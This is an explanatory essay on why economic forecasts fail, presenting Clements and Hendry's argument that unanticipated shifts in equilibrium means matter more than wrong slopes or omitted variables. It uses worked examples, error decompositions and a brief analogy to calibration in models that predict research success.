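# Location shifts as the main cause of forecast failure, and what they imply for learned research judgment

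## What is forecast failure, and what exactly do Clements and Hendry claim?

Economic forecasting means predicting quantities such as inflation, unemployment and national output, usually with a statistical model fitted to past data. Some forecasts miss by a lot. In November 2021, for example, the Bank of England forecast that UK inflation would be 3.4% at the end of 2022. It reached 9.2%, according to *Why can economic forecasts go wrong?*, an Economics Observatory explainer by the Oxford economists Jennifer Castle and David Hendry.

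Hendry and Michael Clements, an econometrician long at the University of Warwick, have worked since the early 1990s on why such episodes recur. They set out their theory in two books, *Forecasting Economic Time Series* (1998) and *Forecasting Non-Stationary Economic Time Series* (1999). They argue that forecasts fail mainly because the long-run average of the thing being forecast has moved while the model still contains the old one. They say wrong coefficients, missing variables and imprecise estimates matter much less than most people would guess.

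### The basic terms, on one fitted line

Suppose an economist plots each year's unemployment rate against the rate of the year before and fits a straight line through the points. With invented numbers, the result might be:

this year's rate = 1 + 0.8 × last year's rate + error

The 1 is the intercept, the height of the line where last year's rate is zero. The 0.8 is the slope, the amount the outcome changes when a predictor (here, last year's rate) rises by one unit. The error is the difference between the actual outcome and the line in a given year, and it averages zero over the data used for fitting.

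Without errors, unemployment would settle at 5%, the only rate that stays the same from one period to the next, because 1 + 0.8 × 5 = 5. This is the equilibrium mean, the long-run average to which unemployment and the fitted model's forecasts return. *Improving models and forecasts after equilibrium-mean shifts* (Castle, Doornik and Hendry, 2024) gives the general formula μ = γ / (1 − ρ), where μ is the equilibrium mean, γ is the intercept and ρ is the slope, which lies between −1 and 1.

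The forecast origin is the date at which someone makes a forecast. If unemployment is 7% at the origin, the line gives 6.6% for the next year, then about 6.3%, then 6.0%, closing a fifth of the remaining gap to 5% each year. This pull toward 5% is useful as long as unemployment is in fact heading there.

The line is only a model of the data generation process, the mechanism that actually produces the data. For unemployment, that mechanism would include hiring, wage bargaining, government policy and the way statisticians count the jobless, and nobody observes all of it. Economists call a process stationary (strictly, weakly stationary) when its mean and variance stay constant over time, so that past data are representative of future data.

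A location shift is a change in the equilibrium mean. If the intercept in the example rises from 1 to 1.4, the equilibrium mean rises from 5% to 7%. A rise in the slope from 0.8 to about 0.857, with the intercept still at 1, has the same effect. Castle and colleagues call this an induced shift to distinguish it from the direct kind. A change in the intercept doesn't always cause a location shift, because a change in the slope can offset it. For example, an intercept of 2.5 with a slope of 0.5 again gives an equilibrium mean of 5%.

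### Failure is different from inaccuracy

In *Economic Forecasting in a Changing World*, Clements and Hendry (2008) say forecast failure occurs when forecasts are significantly less accurate than expected from the model's past fit or an earlier forecasting record. They distinguish this from poor forecasts, which are less accurate than a rival model's or than a user needs. Some series are so volatile that every forecast of them is poor.

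A forecasting model fails when its errors are larger than its past record would lead people to expect. A model of yearly share returns that missed by 15 percentage points on average in the past, and still does, is poor but has not failed. A model of unemployment that used to miss by 0.2 points and now misses by 0.8 has failed, even though it is far more accurate than the model of share returns.

Statistical tests follow the same logic. A test by the econometricians Raffaella Giacomini and Barbara Rossi compares the average loss (a measure of how serious the errors are) over the forecast period with the average loss over the fitting period. According to the review *Structural Breaks in Time Series* (2018), the difference should average zero if there is no forecast failure. A difference too large to be due to chance counts as failure.

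The definition of forecast failure leaves the cause open, so Clements and Hendry's explanation is a separate claim, and it has competitors. The same review points out that losses can grow or shrink simply because the economy's shocks have become larger or smaller, so a detected failure is not always a reason to drop the model. *Tests for Forecast Instability and Forecast Failure under a Continuous Record Asymptotic* (2018) treats failure chiefly as a forecaster's failure to notice that a variable's predictive power has changed, which is closer to a change in slope coefficients than to a location shift.

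A forecast failure may also be temporary. If the data available when the forecasts were made were wrong and statisticians later correct them, the model may fit the revised data as well as it did before, even though its forecasts were bad. Clements and Hendry distinguish this from predictive failure after the event, in which the model's coefficients are found not to be constant even when all the data are available.

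They are mainly interested in failure that persists. Hendry and Mizon, in *Reformulating Empirical Macro-econometric Modelling*, call repeated mis-forecasting "systematic failure". It usually appears as a run of errors with the same sign, such as forecasts that are too low for three quarters in a row. Castle, Doornik and Hendry say in *A Novel Approach to Forecasting after Large Forecast Errors* that a sequence of increasingly large errors with the same sign most probably indicates a sudden, unexpected shift.

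### Squared error, bias and variance

To see why the sign matters, it helps to split the usual measure of accuracy in two. The mean squared forecast error is the average of the squared errors, where each error is the outcome minus the forecast. Clements and Hendry (2010), in *Forecasting from Mis-specified Models in the Presence of Unanticipated Location Shifts*, use the standard decomposition, which for a single variable is:

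mean squared forecast error = bias² + variance

The bias is the average error. The variance measures how widely the errors scatter around that average.

A model whose last four errors were +2, +1, +3 and +2 percentage points has a mean squared forecast error of 4.5, the average of 4, 1, 9 and 4. The average error is 2, and its square accounts for 4 of the 4.5. The other 0.5 is variance. If the errors were +2, −1, −3 and +2 instead, the mean squared forecast error would still be 4.5, but the average error would be zero and the whole 4.5 would be variance.

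Both records have a mean squared forecast error of 4.5, but they call for different responses. In the run of positive errors, adding 2 points to every forecast would have cut that figure to 0.5, while no constant adjustment would have helped with the mixed errors. The mean squared error includes the square of the bias, so when the average error doubles from 2 to 4 points, the bias's contribution rises from 4 to 16.

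Forecasters use squared error partly for convenience. Clements and Hendry say that forecasts should in principle be judged by their value to their users, but macroeconomists can seldom specify how much harm a given error does. They also warn that with several variables and forecasts several steps ahead, the ranking of two models can depend on whether errors are measured in the level of a variable or in its change. The split into bias and variance holds in either case.

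### Two sets of assumptions about models and economies

In their books, Clements and Hendry assume only that models are simplified representations that are wrong in many ways, and that economies both evolve and suddenly shift. The theory they set out to replace assumes that the model represents the economy well and that the economy's structure stays relatively unchanged. *Economic Forecasting* (Hendry and Clements, 2001) traces those two assumptions to work such as that of the economist Lawrence Klein (1971).

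The older assumptions lead to strong theorems. Hendry (2008) explains the main one in *The Econometrics of Macroeconomic Forecasting*, the text of his 1993 presidential address to the Royal Economic Society. If the model coincides with the data generation process, its forecasts are unbiased, and no other forecast from the same information has a smaller mean squared forecast error. Adding further variables cannot improve the forecasts. Under the weaker assumptions, most textbook results about forecasting no longer follow, as the comparison below shows.

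| | Older theory | Clements and Hendry |
|---|---|---|
| The model | A good representation of the economy | Simplified, and wrong in many ways |
| The economy | Relatively unchanged | Evolves, and sometimes shifts abruptly |
| The model that best fits the past | Generally forecasts best | Need not forecast best |
| Averaging forecasts from several models | Should not help | Can help, because biases may offset each other |
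| Forecasts further ahead | Less accurate than near ones | Sometimes more accurate than near ones |
| Calculated ranges for the outcome | A good guide to likely errors | Can be seriously misleading |

The right-hand column mostly lists things that cannot be guaranteed. Clements and Hendry say that when the model is wrong and the economy can shift, one cannot prove that well-fitting models, or variables that really drive the economy, will give better forecasts than the alternatives. They do not say that such models usually forecast badly or that such variables are useless for prediction. In quiet periods the older theory may serve well enough, and they accept that a well-tested model built on real causes will then tend to outperform its rivals.

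Forecast failure requires both of the weaker assumptions, that the model is wrong and that the economy changes in a way the model does not follow. A model that matched the economy's mechanism at every date would change with it, and Hendry shows that its forecasts would keep their good properties through a shift. He also calls that assumption extremely strong and not empirically relevant. If the model is wrong but the economy is stationary, forecasts are on average about as accurate as the model's past fit suggested.

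For the same reason, whether a change counts as a "break" depends partly on the model. Clements and Hendry give the example of a process whose coefficients change at a known date. A model with fixed coefficients breaks down at that date, but a model that includes a variable switching on then, and lets its coefficients differ before and after, has constant parameters throughout. In practice, forecasters seldom know the date or size of the change until some time afterwards.

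### The claim and its scope

The wording of the claim has varied. The summary of the 1999 book calls shifts in deterministic factors during the forecast period "the dominant source of systematic failure", and adds that they interact with faults in the model and its estimation. Hendry and Mizon write, slightly more cautiously, of "a dominant cause". In their 2010 chapter, Clements and Hendry say that "unanticipated location shifts are the key culprit". A deterministic factor is a part of the model whose future values the forecaster knows in advance, such as an intercept or a straight-line trend, so the claim also covers a change in a long-run growth rate.

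Taken together, these statements mean roughly that when a model pulls its forecasts back to a fixed equilibrium, the main source of systematic forecast failure is an unanticipated and lasting shift in that equilibrium or in the trend.

These models form a very large class that includes ordinary regressions, vector autoregressions (systems in which each variable depends on the past values of all of them), the general-equilibrium models common in central banks, and many models of financial volatility. The multi-author survey *Forecasting* (2020) repeats the finding that forecasts from this class are not robust to abrupt changes in the equilibrium. Forecasting methods that simply repeat the last observed value are outside this class, and their forecasts recover soon after a shift.

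The shift also has to last, because a jump that reverses after one period causes one or two large misses but no systematic error. If a shift happens after a forecast is made, any method that did not predict it will miss, and Clements and Hendry say they "do not claim prescience". Their theory addresses the run of bad forecasts that follows, when the shift is already in the data but the model keeps predicting a return to the old average.

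Location shifts are called the "main" cause because Hendry and Clements rank shifts in deterministic terms as the most damaging of nine possible sources of forecast error. They say that any of the nine, alone or in combination, could cause serious errors. Next in the ranking are mistakes that act like such a shift, for example leaving a trend out of the model or starting from a wrong figure at the forecast origin. Larger shocks reduce accuracy, but it seems to take very large ones to cause systematic failure. Hendry and Mizon deny that wrong specification, poor data, overlapping predictors, too many variables or inconsistent estimation would cause systematic failure by themselves, though all of them could still make forecasts worse.

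Part of the claim is nearly a matter of arithmetic. Errors that run in one direction have a non-zero average, so the forecasts and the outcomes must have different means. Clements and Hendry nearly say this themselves when they write that if the model has captured every past shift correctly, a non-zero average error implies a new location shift. How often large shifts happen, and whether changed slopes produce many of them, is open to dispute. The claim is harder to defend if failure means any significant loss of accuracy, with or without a consistent sign, because changes in slopes or in the size of shocks can raise the variance of the errors while leaving the bias at zero.

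### The question for research judgment

A similar problem could arise for a learned research judge, a model trained on past research outcomes to predict which ideas or projects will succeed. Such a model can be wrong about the base rate of success, which is the share of projects of a given kind that succeed. It can also be wrong about which features are associated with a higher or lower chance of success.

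If a judge is trained on a field where 20 projects in 100 succeeded, and the field gets harder so that only 10 in 100 now succeed, the judge's probabilities will be too high on average, even if it still picks out the better projects. Statisticians call this a calibration problem. If the success rate instead stays at 20 in 100 but a promising pilot result no longer goes with success, the average probability may be right, but the judge will rank projects less accurately, which is a discrimination problem. The lower success rate looks like a location shift and the change in what a pilot result predicts looks like a changed slope, which would suggest that the lower success rate is the greater danger. But Clements and Hendry's result may not carry over to research projects, because they worked it out for economic time series, which are mostly continuous quantities that a forecaster can check every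 month or quarter. A research project either succeeds or fails, and it may take years to find out which.

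## Why do wrong slopes and omitted variables not cause forecast failure by themselves?

Every economic model leaves something out and has slopes that are at least slightly wrong. If these faults were enough to cause forecast failure, forecasts would fail almost all the time. A short piece of algebra shows why they aren't enough. *An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks* (Castle, Clements and Hendry, 2016) gives it for any number of predictors, but two are enough to follow the argument.

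### The regression in deviations from means

Suppose a variable y depends on two predictors, z1 and z2, whose values the forecaster knows at the forecast origin:

y = −3 + 2 × z1 + 1 × z2 + error

In the long run z1 averages 5 and z2 averages 3. The predictors and the error are independent of one another, and each has a standard deviation of 1. The mean of y is therefore −3 + 10 + 3 = 10. Subtracting each predictor's mean, and adjusting the constant to compensate, gives the same equation in mean-deviation form:

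y = 10 + 2(z1 − 5) + 1(z2 − 3) + error

If the means of the predictors are κ1 and κ2, then y = β0 + β1z1 + β2z2 + ε can be rewritten as y = θ0 + β1(z1 − κ1) + β2(z2 − κ2) + ε, where θ0 = β0 + β1κ1 + β2κ2. The constant θ0 is the mean of y, and every term after it averages zero.

### Leaving out a predictor or getting its slope wrong

A forecaster who doesn't know that z2 matters will predict 10 + 2(z1 − 5). Her forecast error is whatever she left out plus the original error:

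outcome − forecast = (z2 − 3) + error

Both terms average zero, so her forecasts are unbiased. The variance of her errors is 1 + 1 = 2, compared with 1 for the full equation. But it was also 2 over the data she used to fit the model, so she could already expect errors of this size. A test for forecast failure would not detect any, even though her mean squared error is twice what it could have been.

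A wrong slope has a similar effect. If she includes both predictors but uses a slope of 1.5 for z1 instead of 2, her error is 0.5(z1 − 5) plus the original error. Her error still averages zero, and its variance is 0.25 + 1 = 1.25 both before and after the forecast origin.

This depends on the constant adjusting to the wrong slope. Changing the 2 to 1.5 in the original equation and leaving the −3 alone would give forecasts that average 7.5, which is 2.5 too low. Least squares, the standard way of fitting a line, avoids this because it makes the errors average zero over the sample whenever the model has a constant.

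The predictors don't have to be independent either. Castle and Hendry show in *Model Selection in Under-specified Equations Facing Breaks* that the slope on an included variable absorbs part of the effect of an omitted variable correlated with it. If z2 tended to rise by 0.5 when z1 rose by 1, the fitted slope on z1 would be 2.5. That slope would mislead a policymaker who wanted to know what changing z1 would do, but the forecasts would still be unbiased, with an error variance of 1.75.

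The result also holds for nonlinear relationships. Hendry (2005), in *Unpredictability and the Foundations of Economic Forecasting*, shows that the best prediction from incomplete information is still correct on average, though less accurate than the best prediction from full information.

### When the mean of the omitted predictor moves

Now let the mean of z2 rise from 3 to 6 after the forecast origin, while the equation for y stays the same. The mean of y rises from 10 to 13. The forecaster who left out z2 still predicts 10 + 2(z1 − 5), so her error becomes:

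outcome − forecast = 3 + (z2 − 6) + error

The last two terms still average zero and have a combined variance of 2. The 3 is a bias that raises the mean squared error to 9 + 2 = 11, more than five times what she would have expected from her past record. Her model hasn't changed, and the omission has become harmful only because a mean moved.

If a forecaster had z2 in her model and observed its rise in time, her mean squared error would have stayed at 1. In Hendry's example of the mid-1970s oil crisis, models without oil prices would have mis-forecast inflation, but so would models with them, unless they could also forecast the crisis. Afterwards, only an inflation equation that included the oil price could account for what had happened.

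A wrong slope similarly biases forecasts when the mean of its variable shifts. If the mean of z1 rises from 5 to 8, the model with a slope of 1.5 predicts an increase of 4.5 in y, but the true increase is 6. The forecasts are then 1.5 too low on average, and the mean squared error rises from 1.25 to 3.5.

In this example, forecasts become biased only if a mean shifts, but they can become less accurate without such a shift. If the standard deviation of the omitted z2 doubled while its mean stayed at 3, the forecasts would remain unbiased but their mean squared error would rise from 2 to 5, which would count as a non-systematic forecast failure.

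### Exceptions

The argument holds only if every omitted or distorted term averages zero, and a missing intercept does not. A forecaster who used 2(z1 − 5) + 1(z2 − 3) without the 10 would be 10 too low on average. Castle and colleagues count this as an exception because the forecasts are biased even though nothing has changed. But past errors would show the same bias, so it would surprise only someone who had judged the model by the scatter of its errors and ignored their average.

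Omitting a trend is more dangerous. Suppose y grows by 0.1 a year and a forecaster fits a constant to 40 years of data. The constant is too high at the start and too low at the end, so her errors average zero over those years. Her forecast is about 2 too low in the first year after the sample and about 3 too low in the tenth. The mean of y rises throughout, even though the process generating y follows the same rule.

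Another exception arises in the tests for forecast failure when errors are autocorrelated, meaning that each tends to resemble the one before. This can easily happen when a model omits a slow-moving variable. If z2 stays above 3 for several years, the forecasts will be too low for several years, even though the errors still average zero in the long run. A run of 20 similar errors contains much less information than 20 independent ones. Standard formulas ignore this and understate the standard errors, which measure how far an estimate is likely to be from the truth. As Castle and colleagues explain, citing 1982 work by Corsi, Pollock and Prakken, tests then report too often that a model has broken down.

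Autocorrelated errors can cause many false alarms in tests of whether a regression has changed between two periods. Giles and Scott (1991) studied one common test in *Some Consequences of Using the Chow Test*. When nothing has changed, a test set at the 5% level should give a false alarm 5% of the time. They calculated that with an autocorrelation of 0.9, the rate would be 30% to 60% in samples of 20 observations, depending on the data, and 50% to 80% in samples of 60. The usual remedy is to add earlier values of the variables to the model until the remaining errors are no longer autocorrelated. This should remove the false alarms caused by autocorrelation, though the model may still be misspecified.

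Overfitting can also make ordinary forecasts look like failures, because a model that keeps whichever variables happen to fit will match the past better than it should. In simulations reported in *Modelling methodology and forecast failure*, Clements and Hendry found little evidence of this for "general-to-specific" selection, in which the economist starts with a large model and removes variables that don't seem to matter. Tests for forecast failure did not reject much more often than they were designed to. This result may not hold for less careful searches.

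### Necessary but not sufficient

Forecast failure requires a misspecified model, but misspecification isn't sufficient, as the forecaster who left out z2 showed while its mean stayed at 3.

A model can be exactly right about the past and still fail. Suppose the forecaster has the full equation, with every coefficient correct, and the constant in mean-deviation form then rises from 10 to 13. Her forecasts are now 3 too low on average, and they stay too low until she changes the constant. The model was correct when she fitted it, but it is misspecified for the period she is forecasting. Forecast failure requires the model to be misspecified only for the forecast period, so it doesn't prove that the economist built a bad model.

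The table compares the cases, assuming that the forecaster knows the coefficients she uses without estimation error.

| Forecasting model | Change after the forecast origin | Bias | Mean squared error expected from past fit | Actual mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z2 left out | None | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Slope of 1.5 on z1 | None | 0 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| z2 left out | Mean of z2 rises from 3 to 6 | 3 | 2 | 11 |
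| Slope of 1.5 on z1 | Mean of z1 rises from 5 to 8 | 1.5 | 1.25 | 3.5 |
| Full equation | Mean of z2 rises from 3 to 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Full equation | Constant rises from 10 to 13 | 3 | 1 | 10 |

Although omitting variables doesn't cause forecast failure by itself, it adds to the risk, because the mean of each omitted variable can shift without the forecaster noticing. How much this matters in practice depends on how often such means shift, which we can't learn from the algebra.

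### Estimation error and simpler models

In practice, forecasters estimate their coefficients from a limited sample, so each estimate misses the true value by a random amount. An error in a slope multiplies a deviation that averages zero, so it adds variance but no bias. An error in the intercept moves every forecast made from that sample in the same direction, but it is usually small. With 100 observations and an error variance of 1, the estimated mean of y is typically off by about 0.1, which adds 0.01 to the mean squared error. Each slope adds roughly the same amount, so estimating the full equation raises its mean squared error from 1 to about 1.03.

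Because estimating a slope adds error, a simplified model can forecast better than an estimated version of the true one. Suppose the true slope on z2 were 0.05 instead of 1. Leaving z2 out would add 0.05², or 0.0025, to the mean squared error, while estimating its slope would add about 0.01. The two increases are equal at a true slope of 0.1, and leaving z2 out is far worse at the original slope of 1.

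In *Selecting a Model for Forecasting*, Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2018) generalise this into a rule that a variable should be kept if its non-centrality, roughly the true slope divided by the standard error of its estimate, is greater than 1. With 100 observations, dropping a variable whose non-centrality is zero reduces the mean squared error by only 1%, while dropping one whose non-centrality is 4 raises it by 15%. They therefore favour keeping variables that the usual 5% significance test would reject. But forecasters never know the true non-centrality, so they will sometimes drop a useful variable or keep a useless one.

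Dropping a relevant variable can increase forecast error much more when the means of the predictors shift. *Selecting a Model for Forecasting* calculates that, if the forecaster knows the predictors' new values, dropping the variable with a non-centrality of 4 makes the mean squared error 3.7 times as large, compared with 1.15 times without a shift. If she has to assume that the predictors will be at their old averages, keeping the variable makes almost no difference, because nearly all of the error comes from the shift she missed.

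Extra variables can also harm forecasts when their means shift. A variable unrelated to y will still get a small non-zero slope by chance, so a large jump in that variable will move the forecasts even though y hasn't moved. In one of the study's simulations, only the irrelevant variables shifted. A model containing all the candidate variables, given their true future values, had a mean squared error of 6.71, compared with 1.15 for a model using only past values of y.

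Simple methods often do well in forecasting competitions. Hendry and Clements attribute this mainly to how quickly those methods adapt after a shift, not to their simplicity. They point out that a straight-line trend is also simple but forecasts badly.

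## Why does a shift in the equilibrium mean cause forecast failure?

If the constant in a simple regression rises by 3, the forecasts are 3 too low until someone updates the model's constant. Most economic series also depend on their own past values, and economists' forecasting models include those values. In such a model, a mean shift affects the forecasts gradually and can be hard to see at first. The simplest example is a first-order autoregression, in which each value depends on the one before.

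### The forecast error after a mean shift

In deviations from its equilibrium mean μ, the autoregression is:

y(t) − μ = ρ[y(t−1) − μ] + shock

Suppose a forecaster knows μ and the slope ρ exactly. Any gap between y and its mean shrinks by a factor of ρ each period, so a share ρ^h (ρ multiplied by itself h times) remains after h periods. From a forecast origin T, she therefore predicts:

forecast = μ + ρ^h [y(T) − μ]

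Just after she makes the forecast, the equilibrium mean moves to μ* while the slope stays the same. The outcome is then:

outcome = μ* + ρ^h [y(T) − μ*] + accumulated shocks

When we subtract the forecast from the outcome, y(T) cancels:

outcome − forecast = (1 − ρ^h)(μ* − μ) + accumulated shocks

The shocks average zero, so the forecast bias is (1 − ρ^h)(μ* − μ). This bias is the same whether y was high or low at the forecast origin.

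The table gives the results for a slope of 0.8, shocks with a standard deviation of 1, and a mean that rises from 10 to 14. For normally distributed shocks, the last column shows how often the outcome falls inside the range the forecaster believes has a 95% chance of containing it.

| Periods ahead | Bias | Mean squared error expected from past fit | Actual mean squared error | Outcomes inside the "95%" range |
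|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.64 | 87% |
| 4 | 2.36 | 2.31 | 7.89 | 66% |
| 10 | 3.57 | 2.75 | 15.49 | 42% |

The bias grows with the horizon because the forecasts approach 10 while the outcomes approach 14. At long enough horizons, the forecasts are 4 points too low on average.

Making a new forecast every period doesn't remove the bias. If y starts at 10 and no further shocks occur, it rises to 10.8 in the first period after the shift and 11.44 in the second. But from 10.8 the model forecasts 10.64, so it predicts a fall while y is rising. Once y has settled at 14, the model forecasts 13.2. In each case the forecast is 0.8 too low. In *Economic Forecasting in Theory and Practice*, an interview by Ericsson (2016), Hendry describes how forecasts and outcomes move in opposite directions in this way. Hendry and Mizon (2011), in *An Open-model Forecast-error Taxonomy*, conclude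 that systematic failure persists until the forecaster changes the model.

It may take several one-step forecasts to detect the shift. With a bias of 0.8 and shocks of standard deviation 1, about 79% of the errors are positive, compared with 50% before the shift. The average error typically reaches two standard errors, the usual threshold for statistical significance, after about six forecasts.

The one-step bias is smaller when ρ is closer to 1, because the forecasts return to the old mean more slowly. With ρ = 0.95, it would be only 0.2. A forecaster who repeats the latest value doesn't use the old mean at all, so in the original example her average error would fall from 0.8 to 0.64, then to 0.51, and eventually to zero.

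### The same model after a slope change

Now let the slope fall from 0.8 to 0.4 while the mean stays at 10. The one-step forecast error becomes:

outcome − forecast = (0.4 − 0.8)[y(T) − 10] + shock

If y is 12.5 at the forecast origin, the model forecasts 12 but the outcome averages 11, so the forecast is too high by 1 on average. If y is 7.5, the model forecasts 8 but the outcome averages 9, so the forecast is too low by 1 on average. Since y is above 10 as often and as far as it is below, these errors cancel and the forecasts are unbiased overall.

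The forecasts do become less accurate. Just after the change, y still varies as widely as it did under the old slope, and the one-step mean squared error is about 1.44 instead of 1. It falls to about 1.19 once the data have settled under the new slope. Forecasts made four periods ahead from the settled data are more accurate than the forecaster expected, with a mean squared error of 1.37 instead of 2.31, because a lower slope makes the series less variable.

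A mean shift isn't always worse than a slope change. If the mean had risen by about 2.2 points instead of 4, the one-step mean squared error would have been 1.19, the same as for the slope change. But the smaller mean shift would still produce one-sided errors that grow with the horizon. A slope change can do this too if it moves the equilibrium mean, but here the mean stayed at 10.

In a 2008 simulation of a two-variable system, Clements and Hendry changed all the intercepts and slopes by 30 to 100 times the standard deviation of the shocks but kept the equilibrium means fixed. The plotted series looked almost the same as without the changes. When they moved only the equilibrium means, by three standard deviations, the series changed drastically.

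### The taxonomy of forecast errors

Real forecasters don't know μ and ρ, and their latest data may be wrong. To separate the consequences, Clements and Hendry use what they call a taxonomy, which splits the forecast error into parts that sum to it. The table adapts one of several versions, Hendry and Mizon's one-step taxonomy, to a single autoregression.

Here μ and ρ are the true values before a change, and μ* and ρ* are the true values after it. The estimates from the forecaster's sample are μ̂ and ρ̂, whose averages over many possible samples are μₑ and ρₑ. The recorded value of y at the forecast origin is ŷ(T).

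| Source of error | Contribution to the one-step error | Does it average zero? |
|---|---|---|
| Slope change | (ρ* − ρ)[y(T) − μ] | Yes |
| Mean change | (1 − ρ*)(μ* − μ) | No |
| Misspecified slope | (ρ − ρₑ)[y(T) − μ] | Yes |
| Misspecified mean | (1 − ρₑ)(μ − μₑ) | Only if the model has the right mean |
| Estimated slope | (ρₑ − ρ̂)[y(T) − μ] | Yes, approximately |
| Estimated mean | (1 − ρₑ)(μₑ − μ̂) | Yes, over many samples |
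| Mismeasured forecast origin | ρₑ[y(T) − ŷ(T)] | Only if the data errors average zero |
| Future shock | ε(T+1) | Yes |

Hendry and Mizon also include two small terms for interactions with estimation errors, and one term for omitted variables. The omitted-variable term averages zero. If a shift in an omitted variable's mean moves the mean of y, that effect appears under "mean change".

A slope change adds a term to the one-step forecast error equal to the difference between the new and old slopes times y(T) − μ, the distance of y from its mean at the forecast origin. This distance averages zero across forecast origins, though it is rarely zero at any one of them. If y is at its mean when the forecast is made, a slope change has no effect on the one-step error. Hendry told Ericsson that he noticed the zero average while presenting an early version of the taxonomy at a seminar.

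The shift in the mean is multiplied by 1 − ρ*, a fixed number, so this term is the same in every forecast and doesn't average out. If the slope stays at 0.8 and the mean shifts by 4, the term is (1 − 0.8) × 4 = 0.8, which is the bias in the earlier example.

**Misspecified slope.** A forecaster might use one past value of y when the true process depends on two. Her slope estimates would then be wrong even when averaged over many samples. This makes her forecasts less accurate, but the slope error again multiplies y(T) − μ, so the forecast error it causes averages zero.

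A **misspecified mean** often comes from an earlier shift that the forecaster didn't model. Suppose y spent 100 periods around 10 and then 100 periods around 14, and she fits one autoregression to all 200. Her estimated mean will be about 12. Her estimated slope will be about 0.92 instead of the true 0.8, because a higher slope helps the model fit a series that moved up and stayed there. Castle and colleagues describe this movement of the estimated slope toward 1. The higher slope reduces the one-step bias to about 0.16, but forecasts ten periods ahead are still about 1.15 too low. She could have found this mistake by checking her past data for shifts, though that wouldn't have revealed a shift that had yet to happen.

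**Estimated slope.** With 100 observations, the estimate of a slope of 0.8 is typically off by about 0.06. The distance of y from its mean has a standard deviation of about 1.67, so the typical effect on the forecast is about 0.1, which adds roughly 0.01 to the mean squared error. Estimates of ρ from small samples also tend to be slightly too low, but this error too multiplies a distance that averages roughly zero.

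The estimate of μ from the same sample is typically off by about 0.5. This error is multiplied by 0.2 in the one-step forecast, so it also moves the forecast by about 0.1. As in a simple regression, the error averages to zero only over many samples, but it is much smaller than the 0.8 error from the mean shift.

If statisticians first report a value of y at the forecast origin that is 1 too low, the next forecast will be 0.8 too low. This effect shrinks to 0.41 four periods ahead and 0.11 ten periods ahead, whereas the effect of a mean shift grows with the horizon. Errors in first estimates bias forecasts on average only if they tend to go in one direction, such as when first estimates are regularly too low.

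It can be hard to tell a data mistake from a new location shift. Hendry warns that a large recent error may reflect only a data mistake, and that a forecaster who treats it as a shift could create systematic errors.

**Future shock.** Nobody can predict this part from past information, and it averages zero by construction.

The taxonomy lists possible sources of error, but it can't identify which of them caused a particular error. When a model also includes outside variables that need separate forecasts, Hendry and Mizon count 19 terms and conclude that tracing an observed error to its source must be nearly impossible.

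### A version for any forecasting model

The table applies only to an autoregression. Hendry (2000), in *A General Forecast-error Taxonomy*, proposed a version that doesn't depend on a particular model. In his 2005 paper on unpredictability, Hendry writes the one-step error as the sum of six differences, which in words are:

1. **Unpredictable shock:** the outcome minus the best prediction that anyone could make from all the relevant past information.
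2. **Incomplete information:** the best prediction from all that information minus the best prediction from the part the forecaster uses.
3. **Change in the economy:** the best prediction from the forecaster's information now minus what the same information would have implied before the change.
4. **Approximation:** the best prediction under the old conditions minus the prediction from the forecaster's model.
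5. **Measurement:** the model's prediction with accurate data minus its prediction with the data actually available.
6. **Estimation:** the prediction with the model's intended coefficients minus the prediction with the estimated ones.

Each difference begins with the prediction that ended the one before, so when the differences are added, the intermediate predictions cancel and only the outcome minus the final forecast remains. The first two differences average zero because the shock is unpredictable and the best prediction from limited information is still correct on average.

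The change in the economy biases the forecasts only if it changes the average of y. Even a complete change in how y responds to other variables would add no bias if that average stayed the same. The last three differences can cause bias if the model has the wrong mean for the past, if the latest data are consistently too high or too low, or if estimation is biased.

This general version shows which errors can be systematic. To predict their size, the forecaster needs a particular model, such as the autoregression with its factor of 1 − ρ^h.

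Clements and Hendry (2006), in *Forecasting with Breaks*, apply the taxonomy to forecasts of variances as well as means. Suppose a model of share returns assumes that volatility reverts to a fixed long-run average, and that average then doubles. The model's volatility forecasts will be too low on average, even if its forecasts of returns remain unbiased. So an event that looks like larger scatter to someone forecasting returns can look like a location shift to someone forecasting volatility.

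### Models with long-run relations between variables

Income and consumer spending both grow over time, so neither has a fixed average, but the ratio of spending to income may have one. Economists call variables cointegrated when they drift individually but some combination of them keeps returning to an equilibrium mean.

A vector equilibrium-correction model uses this relation to forecast changes in several variables at once. It forecasts each change as the variable's normal growth rate plus an adjustment that depends on how far the combination is from its equilibrium. When spending is unusually high relative to income, for example, the model may forecast slower growth in spending. Clements and Hendry point out that this adjustment keeps the forecasts of related series from drifting apart and can make them more accurate.

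A model that forecasts a return to equilibrium has a problem when the equilibrium moves. Suppose that spending normally closes a fifth of any gap from its normal level each quarter, and that easier credit raises that level by 5% relative to income. Spending rises to the new level, but the model still uses the old one, so it forecasts a partial return. Its forecasts of spending growth are then 1 percentage point too low every quarter, which is a large error for a variable that might normally grow by less than 1% a quarter.

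Clements and Hendry derive the general result that the one-step forecast bias equals the shift in the equilibrium mean multiplied by the speed of adjustment. As in the autoregression, this bias is as large in the second period as in the first. A change in the normal growth rate adds another bias, which can increase or partly offset the bias from the shift in the mean.

Economists used to call these "error-correction" models because they represented people correcting earlier departures from equilibrium. Clements and Hendry object to the name because, after the equilibrium has moved, the model's forecasts keep returning to the old one and so repeat the error. Hendry told Ericsson that this had happened to the UK Treasury's forecasts in the late 1980s, and that the poor results were partly his own fault because the Treasury had adopted such models from his work.

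### Is the claim true by definition?

A sceptic could object that Clements and Hendry have only restated the definition of systematic failure. If forecast errors have a non-zero average, forecasts and outcomes must have different means, so tracing systematic failures to shifted means would not be a discovery.

The objection is partly right, since no evidence could overturn the arithmetic. But a non-zero average error doesn't by itself prove that the equilibrium mean has just shifted. In the taxonomy, such an error can also come from a mean that was wrong all along or from the latest figures being regularly too low.

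The algebra also shows that even a very large slope change causes no bias if the means stay fixed, which economists hadn't found obvious. Hendry told Ericsson that in 1979 he linked predictive failure to poorly formulated models, an explanation he later found unhelpful or at least incomplete. In a 1983 paper, he and two co-authors assumed that changes of economic regime would mainly affect slopes. Castle and colleagues note that one way to test their version of the taxonomy is to check that there are no systematic errors after a slope change that leaves the means fixed.

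We can't learn from the algebra what real forecast failures look like. If most of them turned out to involve larger scatter and little bias, the formula for the bias would still be correct, but it wouldn't explain most failures.

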